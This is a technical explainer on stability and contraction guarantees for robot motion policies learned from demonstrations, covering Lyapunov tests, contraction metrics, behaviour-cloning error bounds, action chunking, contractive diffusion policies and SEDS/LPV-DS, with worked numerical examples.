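# Stability and contraction guarantees for robot motion policies learned from demonstrations, and their computational cost

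## What does it mean for a learned motion policy to be stable or contractive?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, programs a robot by showing it a task instead of coding its motion. An expert performs the task a few times, sensors record the trajectories, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces them. *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (Hu, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2024) describes three usual ways to record demonstrations. The expert can guide the robot by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steer it from a distance, for instance with a joystick (teleoperation), or do the task without a robot while sensors record the motion. Recording takes human time, so a data set may hold only a handful of demonstrations per motion, and they cover a small part of the states a robot can be in.

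A motion policy is the rule that training produces, often a differential equation, x' = f(x). The variable x is the robot's state, such as its joint angles or the position of its hand, x' is the velocity of that state, and f is a function with trainable parameters, now usually a neural network. The function gives a velocity at every state, which can be drawn as an arrow at each point of the state space. A computer that starts at some state and follows the arrows in small steps produces a trajectory, called a rollout. Because f depends on the state and not on time, a robot that someone holds back or pushes aside continues from its current state. Hu and colleagues call such policies autonomous and distinguish them from time-dependent ones, x' = f(x, t).

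Control engineers usually use "policy" to mean a map from the measured state to the control input, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) do in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. A policy of the form x' = f(x) instead specifies where the robot should go next, and a separate low-level controller turns this plan into joint torques or velocities. In *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024) list controllers that drive the joints to given positions, compute the torques a motion needs, or compute the joint angles for a given hand pose. They assume, as is usual in this field, that a working controller exists. The definitions below therefore concern the solutions of x' = f(x), and they apply to the physical arm only to the extent that the controller follows the plan.

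### Stability: arriving at the goal

Suppose the task ends at a single goal state x*, where the policy's velocity is zero. The goal is stable if rollouts that start near it stay near it. It is asymptotically stable if nearby solutions "not only stay nearby, but also tend to the equilibrium point" (Yao, *Lyapunov Stability*). It is globally asymptotically stable if rollouts from every other start also converge to it. Both conditions, staying nearby and converging, are necessary because an equilibrium can attract every nearby solution and still be unstable (Schuster, 2024, *Nonlinear Systems and Control*). In that case, solutions that start near the equilibrium can travel far from it before they return.

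The standard way to prove stability without checking infinitely many rollouts is to use a Lyapunov function, a scalar V(x) that works like an energy. V must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every rollout. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of V times f(x), so the condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 involves only the state and needs no simulation. For a global result, V must also grow without limit as x moves away from the goal; otherwise a rollout could escape to infinity while V kept falling. Schoellig and colleagues state the same test in discrete time, where V must drop from each step to the next, and by default only in a neighbourhood of the goal. The global version is the useful one for a robot that people may push anywhere.

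Asymptotic stability guarantees that the state converges to the goal, but not how quickly. For example, consider the one-dimensional policy x' = −x³ with its goal at zero. Along its trajectories, V = x²/2 changes at the rate −x⁴, which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the goal is globally asymptotically stable. The exact solution is x(t) = x(0)/√(1 + 2x(0)²t). From x(0) = 1, the state takes about 50 time units to fall to a tenth of its starting value and about 5,000 to fall to a hundredth, and each further factor of ten takes about a hundred times as long.

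Exponential stability rules this out. It requires constants C and c such that the distance to the goal at time t is at most C·e^(−ct) times the starting distance. Each further tenfold reduction in this bound takes the same time, about 2.3/c. The course slides *MTM5101 Week8* give the matching Lyapunov test, which places the goal at zero and requires V to lie between k₁‖x‖ᵃ and k₂‖x‖ᵃ and to fall at least as fast as k₃‖x‖ᵃ. V therefore shrinks at a rate of at least k₃/k₂, which gives c = k₃/(a·k₂) and C = (k₂/k₁)^(1/a). In the cubic example, V = x²/2 fails the test because x⁴ is far smaller than x² near the goal, and the exact solution shows that no other V can succeed.

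### Contraction: trajectories that approach one another

Contraction is a property of pairs of rollouts. A policy is contractive if there are constants α and γ > 0 such that any two of its rollouts, x_a and x_b, satisfy

‖x_a(t) − x_b(t)‖ ≤ α·e^(−γt)·‖x_a(0) − x_b(0)‖ for all t ≥ 0.

The exponent γ is the contraction rate. The factor α, the overshoot constant, limits how far two trajectories may separate before they converge. With α = 1, the gap never grows. The idea goes back to Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, trace the name "contraction analysis" to Lohmiller and Slotine, whose 1998 paper is the usual reference. Davydov and Bullo also count eight names or formulations for nearly the same condition, which makes older results hard to find.

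Cont ​raction makes trajectories converge to one another, but not necessarily to a goal. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives the time-dependent example x' = −x + eᵗ, whose solutions all converge to one another while growing to infinity. When f does not depend on time, contraction guarantees a single equilibrium that is globally exponentially stable. The convergence is exponential because the definition applies to any two rollouts, and one of them can rest at the equilibrium. The cubic policy x' = −x³ therefore cannot be contractive, because it approaches the goal more slowly than exponentially.

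Exponential stability and contraction both bring two rollouts together eventually, but exponential stability bounds each rollout's distance from the goal, while contraction bounds the gap between the rollouts relative to their initial gap. Suppose someone nudges a robot by one centimetre when it is a metre from its goal. Exponential stability with C = 1 guarantees only that the nudged and undisturbed rollouts are both within e^(−ct) metres of the goal, so they may be nearly two metres apart soon after the nudge. Under contraction with α = 1, the gap is at most one centimetre and shrinks from there. Abyaneh and colleagues therefore prefer contraction for imitation, since a policy that is only stable reaches the target but may stop resembling the expert on the way.

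The bound compares two rollouts of the same policy, so it guarantees that the robot stays near a demonstration only if the policy reproduces that demonstration well from the demonstrated start.

### The Jacobian test and a worked example

Whether a policy is contractive depends on how a tiny displacement δ between two rollouts changes over time. The displacement obeys δ' = J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its squared length changes at the rate δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ, so only the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, determines whether the displacement grows or shrinks at that moment. If the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is at most −γ at every state, every tiny displacement shrinks at rate γ or faster. If two rollouts start far apart, a straight line can join their starting points. Each small piece of that line shrinks at this rate as it moves under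 the policy, so the distance between the rollouts does too. The policy is therefore contractive with rate γ and α = 1.

In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues use an equivalent condition on pairs of states: (f(x_a) − f(x_b))·(x_a − x_b) ≤ −γ‖x_a − x_b‖². This condition needs no derivatives, which is convenient for neural networks whose activation functions have kinks.

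The Jacobian test is sufficient for contraction but not necessary. *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the linear system x' = Ax, where A has the rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues of A are −1, so every rollout converges to zero. But the symmetric part of A, with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), has eigenvalues 1 and −3. The system fails the test because the positive eigenvalue means that some displacements grow at first.

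For example, if a robot running this policy starts at (0, 1), its path is x(t) = e^(−t)·(4t, 1), and its distance from the goal is e^(−t)·√(1 + 16t²). This distance dips slightly, then climbs to about 1.52 times its initial value near t = 0.93, and it stays below the initial value only after about t = 2.17.

The system is still contractive. In a linear system, the difference between two rollouts is also a rollout, so exponential stability and contraction are equivalent. We can also prove contraction with the Jacobian test by rescaling the second coordinate, using z = (x₁, 4x₂). The matrix for z has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and its symmetric part has eigenvalues −0.5 and −1.5. In the z coordinates, the gap between any two rollouts therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5, with no overshoot. The rescaling stretches lengths by a factor between 1 and 4, so converting back to the original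 coordinates multiplies the bound by at most 4, which gives α = 4 and γ = 0.5.

These constants are valid but somewhat loose. The smallest α that works with γ = 0.5 is about 3, and no gap ever exceeds 1.57 times its initial size. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor s > 2 gives a provable rate of γ = 1 − 2/s with α = s, so a factor of 8 gives γ = 0.75 and α = 8. Because a larger s gives a faster rate but a larger overshoot constant α, a quoted contraction rate means little without the α that comes with it.

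### Contraction metrics and changes of coordinates

Rescaling one axis is the simplest case of a contraction metric. In general the metric is a symmetric positive definite matrix M(x), which may vary with the state, and the squared length of a small displacement becomes δᵀM(x)δ. The condition for contraction at rate γ is

M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + M'(x) ⪯ −2γM(x),

where M' is the rate at which M changes along the rollout and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. With M equal to the identity matrix this is the Jacobian test again. In the worked example M is diagonal with entries 1 and 16.

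The metric needs uniform bounds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) includes them in the definition by requiring positive numbers a and b such that all eigenvalues of M(x) lie between a and b at every state. The overshoot constant in ordinary distance is then at most √(b/a), which is √16 = 4 in the example. If the inequality holds only inside some region, the guarantee covers two rollouts only while both rollouts and the shortest path between them, with length measured by M, stay inside that region.

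A nonlinear system that Tsukamoto and colleagues discuss, x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂' = −x₁² − x₂, shows why the uniform bounds matter. The cross terms cancel in the rate of change of ‖x‖², so the distance to the goal at the origin shrinks exactly as e^(−t) from every start. Tsukamoto and colleagues point out that ordinary distance does not prove contraction here. A short calculation gives a stronger result, that no single α covers the whole plane. If one rollout starts at (0, h) with h > 1 and a second starts a tiny distance to the side, the gap between them grows to e^(h−1)/h times its initial size before it shrinks. That factor is about 2.5 for h = 3 and about 810 for h = 10. The system is therefore globally exponentially stable but not globally contractive in the sense of the two-rollout bound. A converse theorem of Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad, on which Jaffe and colleagues rely, guarantees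 a valid metric on any bounded region around the goal, but its α can be very large.

Finding M for a given policy is hard because M is a matrix that must satisfy an inequality at every state. Many learning methods avoid this search by transforming a simple contractive system into a complicated one with a diffeomorphism, a smooth invertible map φ whose inverse is also smooth. A diffeomorphism preserves contraction but changes the metric. If z = φ(x) contracts at rate γ in ordinary distance, then x contracts at the same rate in the metric M(x) = Dφ(x)ᵀDφ(x), where Dφ is the Jacobian of φ. The overshoot constant changes because it depends on how unevenly φ stretches space across places and directions.

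The bounds on M can fail here too. The system z' = −z contracts at rate 1. The map z = sinh x turns it into x' = −tanh x, whose speed is always below 1. A rollout from x = 100 therefore needs roughly 100 time units to get near zero, so no fixed pair of α and γ holds for all starting points. This matters less on a robot with a bounded workspace, because a smooth φ can stretch a closed, bounded region only by a finite amount.

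### Test data and error measures

Experiments on these policies repeatedly use two collections of demonstrations. The LASA handwriting data set contains 30 planar motions drawn by a person on a tablet, with seven demonstrations of each. Every demonstration ends at (0, 0) and has 1,000 samples of position, velocity and acceleration. Researchers also build higher-dimensional versions, which differ between papers. Abyaneh and colleagues create a four-dimensional version by joining position and velocity, whereas Jaffe and colleagues stack two planar curves. Error figures for "LASA-4D" from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

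Robomimic is a set of robot manipulation tasks with 200 to 300 human demonstrations each, recorded by teleoperation. Abyaneh and colleagues use the four tasks Lift, Can, Square and Transport, whose average demonstration length ranges from 48 samples (Lift) to 469 (Transport). They describe the state with either six numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's hand or fourteen for the joint positions and velocities. Unlike the LASA motions, these demonstrations need not end at a common target. A time-independent contractive policy has exactly one equilibrium, so it cannot match all of them to the end.

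The simplest measure of error is the mean squared error, which compares samples of the rollout and the demonstration at equal times. It penalises a robot that follows the right path at the wrong speed. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead pairs the samples in order, lets one sample pair with several from the other trajectory, and uses the pairing with the smallest total distance. Two trajectories along the same path at different speeds then have zero error. For training, Abyaneh and colleagues use soft-DTW, a smoothed version with usable gradients.

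The term "dynamic time warping distance" does not always refer to the same formula. Jaffe and colleagues use it for the average distance from each sample to the nearest sample of the other trajectory, computed in both directions. This measure ignores order, so a rollout that traced the demonstrated curve backwards would score zero.

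## What does behaviour cloning guarantee once the robot leaves the demonstrated states?

Behaviour cloning fits a policy π to demonstrations by supervised learning. Each recorded state x_i is an input, the expert's action u_i in that state is the target output, and training minimises the average of ‖π(x_i) − u_i‖² over all recorded pairs. The action may be a velocity, as in the motion policies above, or a command such as a target position for the robot's hand.

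The behaviour cloning objective involves only the demonstrated states, but on a running robot, each state depends on the actions before it. A slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state the expert did not visit, where the next action may have a larger error. Researchers call this compounding error.

A cloned policy can fit a demonstration closely and still drift far from it. Suppose the policy x' = f(x) differs from the expert's velocity by at most ε at every point of a demonstration, and f changes by at most L‖x − y‖ between any two states x and y. If the rollout and the demonstration start at the same state, the gap between them grows at a rate of at most L times the gap plus ε, so at time t it is at most (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1). With ε = 1 cm/s and L = 1 per second, that allows a gap of almost 1.5 metres after five seconds, and some policies do drift this far. If f instead contracts at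 rate γ = 1 per second with α = 1, the gap never exceeds ε/γ, which is 1 cm. Both policies fit the demonstration equally well, so behaviour cloning, which only makes ε small, does not ensure contraction.

### Quadratic growth when actions are discrete

Early theory dealt with discrete choices, where an action is either right or wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a cloned policy's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone errs with average probability ε in the states the expert visits. The clone visits only those states until its first mistake. If ε_t is the probability of an error at step t, the first mistake falls on step t with probability at most ε_t, and it adds at most 1 to the cost of each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. The total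 extra cost is therefore at most the sum of ε_t·(T − t + 1), which is no more than T²ε.

Some problems do show quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task in which the learner predicts each item from the previous one. One wrong item makes the following items wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes when the learner relies on its own predictions, compared with 0.1 when it always receives the correct previous item.

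The same paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts by training a policy to clone the expert. The robot runs this policy, the expert supplies the right action for every state the robot reached, and the algorithm trains a new policy on all the data so far. This cycle repeats. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε be the error of the best single policy on the states that the learned policies visited. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learned policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited trajectories in each round.

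If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and DAgger's bound grows linearly with T. If one mistake can ruin the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than plain cloning's. DAgger also needs an expert who can label unfamiliar states and a robot that can safely run poor policies to find them.

### An exponential lower bound when actions are continuous

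Counting mistakes does not work for joint velocities or hand positions, because a learned real number almost never equals the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner can use n noise-free samples to recover a function on [0, 1], with slope at most 1, to within an error of about 1/n, yet its predictions may still differ from the true values with probability 1. With ε = 1, the bound T²ε becomes T², which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed T.

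Their own analysis measures the distance between actions. The state evolves as x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t), and the learner does not know F. It receives n demonstrations of H steps and cannot interact further with the expert or the robot. The expert is deterministic, and both the expert's policy and F are smooth with bounded slopes. The dynamics are also stable in a strong sense. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

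‖x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x_1 − y_1‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − v_k‖,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to t, and ρ is below 1. The first term is the contraction bound in discrete time, with C in place of the overshoot constant α and ρ in place of e^(−γ). The second makes the effect of past differences in the actions die out. Simchowitz and his co-authors require this bound both in open loop, where the actions ignore the state, and in closed loop with the expert choosing the actions.

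The result concerns "simple" policies. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its mean action is a smooth function of that state with bounded slope, and any noise added to the mean has the same distribution in every state. A smooth neural network trained on squared error fits this description, and so does a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks on which some algorithm always achieves a training-distribution error of order ε_n = n^(−s/k), where the whole numbers s and k describe the difficulty of the underlying regression problem. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

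min{1.05^H·ε_n, 1/(M·L²)},

where L bounds the policy's slope and M its curvature. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 and about 17,000 for H = 200. The bound does not depend on how the learner uses the data, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning without further interaction. It is a worst-case result, however, and a particular robot task may be much kinder.

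The proof uses two linear systems, x_{t+1} = A_i·x_t + u_t, that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. In one example, A₁ has the rows (1.5, 0.75) and (−0.75, 0), and A₂ has the rows (−0.875, 0.75) and (0, 0). Both systems settle to zero without any action, and in each the expert's action u = −A_i·x brings the state to zero in one step. The relevant demonstrations start on the second axis, at states (0, x₂), where both experts choose (−0.75x₂, 0). These demonstrations don't show how to react to a nonzero x₁.

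Suppose the clone copies this behaviour and adds a term a·x₁ to its first action. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. These factors differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best choice, a = −0.3125, still enlarges the error by a factor of 1.1875 per step in either system, or 31-fold in 20 steps. Taking no action would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert on the second axis. The full construction produces the initial error in x₁ by adding a second region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a nonlinear function that n samples determine only to within about ε_n.

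The lower bound requires that the learner not know F. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the learned policy and the true F together satisfy the stability bound, the extra cost is at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, whatever the horizon. A learner that knew F could restrict itself to such policies. For a motion policy x' = f(x), the plan's dynamics are known because a computer generates the plan by integrating f. Training can therefore restrict f to contractive functions, and the lower bound does not apply to the plan. It is still relevant to the low-level controller and the arm, whose exact response the learner usually does not know.

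The situation is worse if the dynamics may be unstable in open loop. For this case, Simchowitz et al. prove a lower bound proportional to 2^H·ε_n, up to a constant ceiling, provided the state has enough dimensions (on the order of log H). The bound holds for every algorithm that learns only from expert trajectories, even if its policies remember the past, so improving on it requires different data.

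### Policies that escape the bound

For stable dynamics, a policy can escape the construction by giving up any one of the three properties of a simple policy. Consider x_{t+1} = ±ρ·x_t + u_t, where the learner knows ρ > 1 but not the sign. A policy that alternates between −ρx and +ρx brings the state to zero within two steps, but it depends on time. A policy that chooses between the two at random succeeds with probability one half at each step, but its noise depends on the state. A deterministic policy can also switch between them according to the size of x, but it then has infinitely many jumps near zero.

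Robots aren't programmed this way in practice, but popular methods break the same restrictions. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and the randomness in those actions depends on the state. Action chunking predicts a sequence of actions and executes several before the robot measures its state again, so later actions in the chunk depend on an earlier state.

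Simchowitz and colleagues tested diffusion policies and action chunking on their difficult stable system. A policy cloned with squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy had smaller errors, which shrank further when it executed actions in chunks of four or eight. Random actions produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because the stable dynamics kept those errors from growing. As the squared-error policy trained longer, its validation loss fell but its rollout error rose, so a low validation loss is weak evidence that a cloned policy is safe to run.

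### When stable dynamics protect the clone

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved the observation about chunking under two assumptions in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They assume that the true dynamics satisfy the stability bound in open loop, and that the predicted chunks are what some policy would produce in a simulated system, with the policy and system stable together. The simulated system need not resemble the real one. If the robot executes sufficiently long chunks, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant, independent of the horizon, times the squared error on the expert's data.

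While the robot executes a chunk of ℓ steps, the stable dynamics shrink the initial error to roughly ρ^ℓ of its size. When the policy next observes the state, its reaction can enlarge the error by up to a factor of G. Errors therefore shrink from chunk to chunk if G·ρ^ℓ < 1. With G = 10 and ρ = 0.9, for example, 22 steps are enough. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action does not help, because the policy then reacts at every step.

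Their experiments are consistent with this account. On Tool Hang, a difficult Robomimic task, success depended mainly on how many actions the robot executed per chunk and much less on how many the network predicted. The actions were target positions for the hand, and a low-level controller stabilised the hand around them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely degraded performance. Velocity commands would not satisfy the assumption either, because a velocity error shifts the position, and the shift persists unless the policy itself responds to it.

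Two later papers question how much of action chunking's benefit comes from stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of earlier observations, which come from states where less error has accumulated. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew. Few states were clearly stable. Errors grew in many of the states where the growth rate could be determined, both when the robot finished its chunk and when the policy replanned. One likely reason is that a position controller pulls back the hand but not an object that the hand has pushed. The theorem still holds, but these measurements suggest that its main assumption often fails in manipulation.

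In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model to predict short sequences of stabilising controllers. To obtain these controllers for training, they assume a procedure that computes feedback gains that stabilise the robot locally around each demonstrated trajectory. The expert may be random and inconsistent, for example by passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, which earlier stability assumptions excluded. Training adds Gaussian noise to the states but not to the target actions, and the robot adds the same kind of noise when it runs the policy.

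Their informal theorem bounds the probability that expert and imitator differ by at least ε at a given time. The bound is a constant times Hε + S/ε², where H is the horizon, S is the sum of the distances between the expert's and the imitator's action distributions along the task, and the constant depends on the low-level controllers. The bound grows only polynomially with H, but it is small only if the imitation is very accurate. With the best choice of ε, both ε and the probability bound scale with the cube root of S, so reducing both tenfold requires reducing S a thousandfold.

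At every noise level in a simulated quadrotor task, policies that predicted gains did better than policies that predicted raw inputs. With large noise, a policy trained with gains on a single demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations without gains or noise, although results varied widely between training runs. Adding noise without gains quickly made the policy worse, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the controllers.

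### Demonstrations that include recovery

Changing the data can also help, even if the dynamics are unstable in open loop. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon if the expert's states at every step are spread smoothly over a region. Demonstrations of a reaching motion rarely meet this condition, because they crowd together near the goal.

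Adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations can widen the range of states in the data. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this so that the data include recoveries, and adjusts the noise to match the expected errors of the trained policy. In a simulated humanoid locomotion task, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger had to execute policies with 80% less reward than the expert. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance by an average of 62% over behaviour cloning.

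Zhang and colleagues prove that even a fixed noise level is enough to bound the trajectory error if the expert is stable in closed loop and the dynamics and policies are smooth. Half the trajectories contain noise, but the recorded label is always the action that the expert intended, without the noise. The squared trajectory error is then at most a constant times T times the squared training error. This result is consistent with the 2^H lower bound, which covers only learners that see undisturbed expert trajectories.

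Injected noise reaches the state through the actions, as a policy's errors do, so the data spread most widely in the directions where the system amplifies action errors. The noise need not explore every direction, because directions in which errors fade need little data. The clean trajectories matter because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. A policy trained only on noisy runs can therefore deviate from the undisturbed path by an amount that more data does not remove.

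In simulated tasks, this one-time noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART. Recording the disturbed actions as labels ruined the policy at high noise levels. Zhang et al. caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Their smoothness assumption is also hard to reconcile with contact, where a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether the gripper touches an object.

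### Contractive Diffusion Policies

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, apply contraction to behaviour cloning in a different place, the process by which a diffusion policy produces one action. For a given robot state s, the policy starts from random noise and solves

da/dt = b(t)·a + h(t)·N(a, s, t)

from t = 1 down to t = 0. Here a is the partly denoised action, t is denoising time and not the robot's time, b and h come from the noise schedule, and N is a trained network that estimates the noise in a. N is a scaled version of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy actions, so its Jacobian with respect to a is called the score Jacobian. Errors in N and in the numerical solver accumulate over the denoising steps, and contraction should damp them.

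The Jacobian of the equation's right side is b(t)·I + h(t)·J, where J is the score Jacobian. By the Jacobian test, the equation contracts if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J stays below −b(t)/h(t). Only J depends on the trained weights, so training adds a penalty on J to the usual denoising loss. One version penalises this largest eigenvalue. Three or four rounds of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, estimate it well enough. The other version adds β·I to the symmetric part and penalises the Frobenius norm of the sum, where β sets the desired margin. A weight balances the penalty against the denoising loss, because too much contraction could merge distinct good actions into one.

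The sign of this condition may be wrong, because the test applies when t increases, but sampling runs backwards in t, which reverses the sign. If a state has a single correct action, the exact noise estimate has the Jacobian I/σ, where σ < 1 is the noise level, and every random start ends at that action. But 1/σ exceeds −b/h, which equals σ for the standard variance-preserving schedule, so the printed condition fails in the case where sampling converges best. The sampled actions draw together in the paper's two-dimensional toy example, so the code may use the opposite sign. If it does not, the gains below need another explanation, perhaps that the penalty makes the network smoother.

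The experiments cover D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, and the four Robomimic tasks, each with low-dimensional states and with camera images. The table compares each version that uses the penalty with the closest method that doesn't.

| Benchmark and measure | Without penalty | With penalty | Training time per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, average normalised return | 61.2 (EDP) | 65.7 | 4,594 s → 5,236 s (+14%) |
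| Robomimic with transformer, average success | 0.64 (DBC) | 0.78 | 7,141 s → 8,554 s (+20%) |
| Robomimic with U-Net, average success | 0.88 (Diffusion Policy) | 0.90 | 8,210 s → 9,056 s (+10%) |

The gain is clear with the transformer but within the reported spread with the U-Net, a convolutional network that was already the strongest baseline. With the U-Net, success rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on Transport from low-dimensional states but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on Square from images. The advantage over the baselines grew when Abyaneh and colleagues kept only a tenth of the D4RL data. On a physical Franka arm, with 20 trials per task, the contractive policy often beat DBC, especially on the two tasks that required precision.

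The overhead of 10% to 20% is modest, but it excludes the search for the penalty weight. Abyaneh, Morissette and their co-authors chose the best weight from a grid of values between 0.001 and 100, and they report that a poor choice can hurt performance. A user who trains one policy for each of six candidate weights spends far more computation on the search than on the penalty.

Even perfect contraction of the denoising process would not guarantee that the robot's trajectories converge. It brings together actions generated from different noise in the same robot state, whereas a contractive motion policy brings together rollouts that start from different robot states. For example, if a robot has dynamics x' = a and its policy outputs a = 2x whatever the initial noise, the denoising process contracts completely, but the distance between two rollouts grows as e^(2t). The penalty also acts only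 on sampled training data and competes with the denoising loss, so a low value does not guarantee anything about other states.

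## How can a learned policy be made to reach its goal from every start?

Global asymptotic stability is a condition on every state, so a good fit to the demonstrations cannot establish it. Most methods therefore restrict the policy f so that some Lyapunov function V falls along every rollout. The choice of V also affects accuracy, because the policy can only reproduce motions along which V falls. In the formulas below, the goal is at x = 0.

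### Mixtures of linear policies

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard introduced SEDS (Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems) in 2011, and Figueroa and Billard introduced LPV-DS (linear parameter-varying dynamical systems) in 2018. Both methods blend K linear policies:

f(x) = Σ γ_k(x)·A_k·x.

Each A_k is a matrix. The weights γ_k(x) are positive, sum to one, and come from a Gaussian mixture model, which fits K bell-shaped clusters to the demonstrations and estimates how likely x is to belong to each. Near the centre of cluster k, the robot roughly follows A_k·x.

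The proof uses V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is symmetric and positive definite. Along a rollout,

V' = Σ γ_k(x)·xᵀ(A_kᵀP + PA_k)x.

If A_kᵀP + PA_k ≺ 0 for every k, this sum is negative at every state except the goal, whatever the weights are. These K matrix inequalities replace a condition on infinitely many states. They also guarantee exponential convergence, because V's relative rate of decrease stays above some positive constant. They do not guarantee contraction, because the Jacobian of f also contains the derivatives of the weights, which the inequalities do not constrain.

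Agrawal, Kussaba and colleagues (2025) put both methods in this form in *Scalable Learning of High-Dimensional Demonstrations*. SEDS fixes P as the identity matrix, so V is the squared distance to the goal, while LPV-DS learns P from the data.

If V is the squared distance to the goal, the robot must get closer to the goal at every moment. Suppose a gripper starts inside a shelf that opens away from the goal, and the expert first pulls it straight back, away from the goal, at 4 cm/s. A SEDS policy must move towards the goal in that state, so its velocity differs from the expert's by more than 4 cm/s however many clusters it has. Abyaneh and Lin's *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems Through Imitation* also identifies motions that do not steadily approach the goal as the main weakness of SEDS.

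LPV-DS relaxes this condition by measuring distance with ellipses instead of circles. For example, SEDS cannot reproduce a motion that runs straight from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) and then straight to the goal, because the distance to the goal grows from 1 to about 1.58 on the first stretch. If P is diagonal with entries 1 and 16, however, V falls steadily from 16 to 6.25 on that stretch, so LPV-DS can fit the motion.

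No choice of P makes V decrease throughout the shelf motion. Every quadratic V satisfies V(cx) = c²V(x), so V quadruples if the gripper backs away from a state p to 2p. For the same reason, V cannot decrease throughout any motion that passes through p and later through cp with c ≥ 1 or c ≤ −1.

Learning P also makes the optimisation problem non-convex, because the inequalities become bilinear, with products of the unknowns P and A_k. Solvers can fail on this problem, especially when the state has many dimensions.

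### More joints and new tasks

Agrawal and colleagues split the large problem into smaller ones. In one experiment, each of a robot's seven joints has its own policy, which receives the other six joint angles as an input w_i. Each joint also has its own function V_i, which must satisfy

V_i' ≤ −ξ_i·V_i + s_i(x_i, w_i).

Here ξ_i is positive, and the quadratic term s_i bounds how much the other joints can increase V_i. After solving the seven small problems, the method looks for weights μ_i that make Σ μ_i·s_i at most zero for all joint angles. With such weights, the sum V = Σ μ_i·V_i decreases for the whole arm.

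The printed theorem allows weights μ_i ≥ 0, which is too weak. If every μ_i is zero, the condition holds for any set of policies, including unstable ones. The proof works if every μ_i is strictly positive.

The composed method learned two seven-joint motions in 101 and 146 seconds, and a physical Franka arm followed both. The solver for plain LPV-DS failed on both. But the composed V is still quadratic, with no terms that mix coordinates from different subsystems. With one joint per subsystem, the ellipsoids on which V is constant must line up with the joint axes, so in principle the method excludes more motions than LPV-DS does.

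LPV-DS also learns one task at a time. In *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks*, Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026) combine demonstrations of different tasks in the same workspace. They turn each Gaussian cluster into a node of a graph and connect one node to another if their clusters overlap enough and the motion at the first points at least partly towards the second. A shortest-path search then selects the clusters that lead from a new start to a new goal. Their "stitching" method uses LPV-DS to fit a single policy to those clusters. The policy has the usual proof that it reaches the goal, but it still can't reproduce the motions that LPV-DS excludes.

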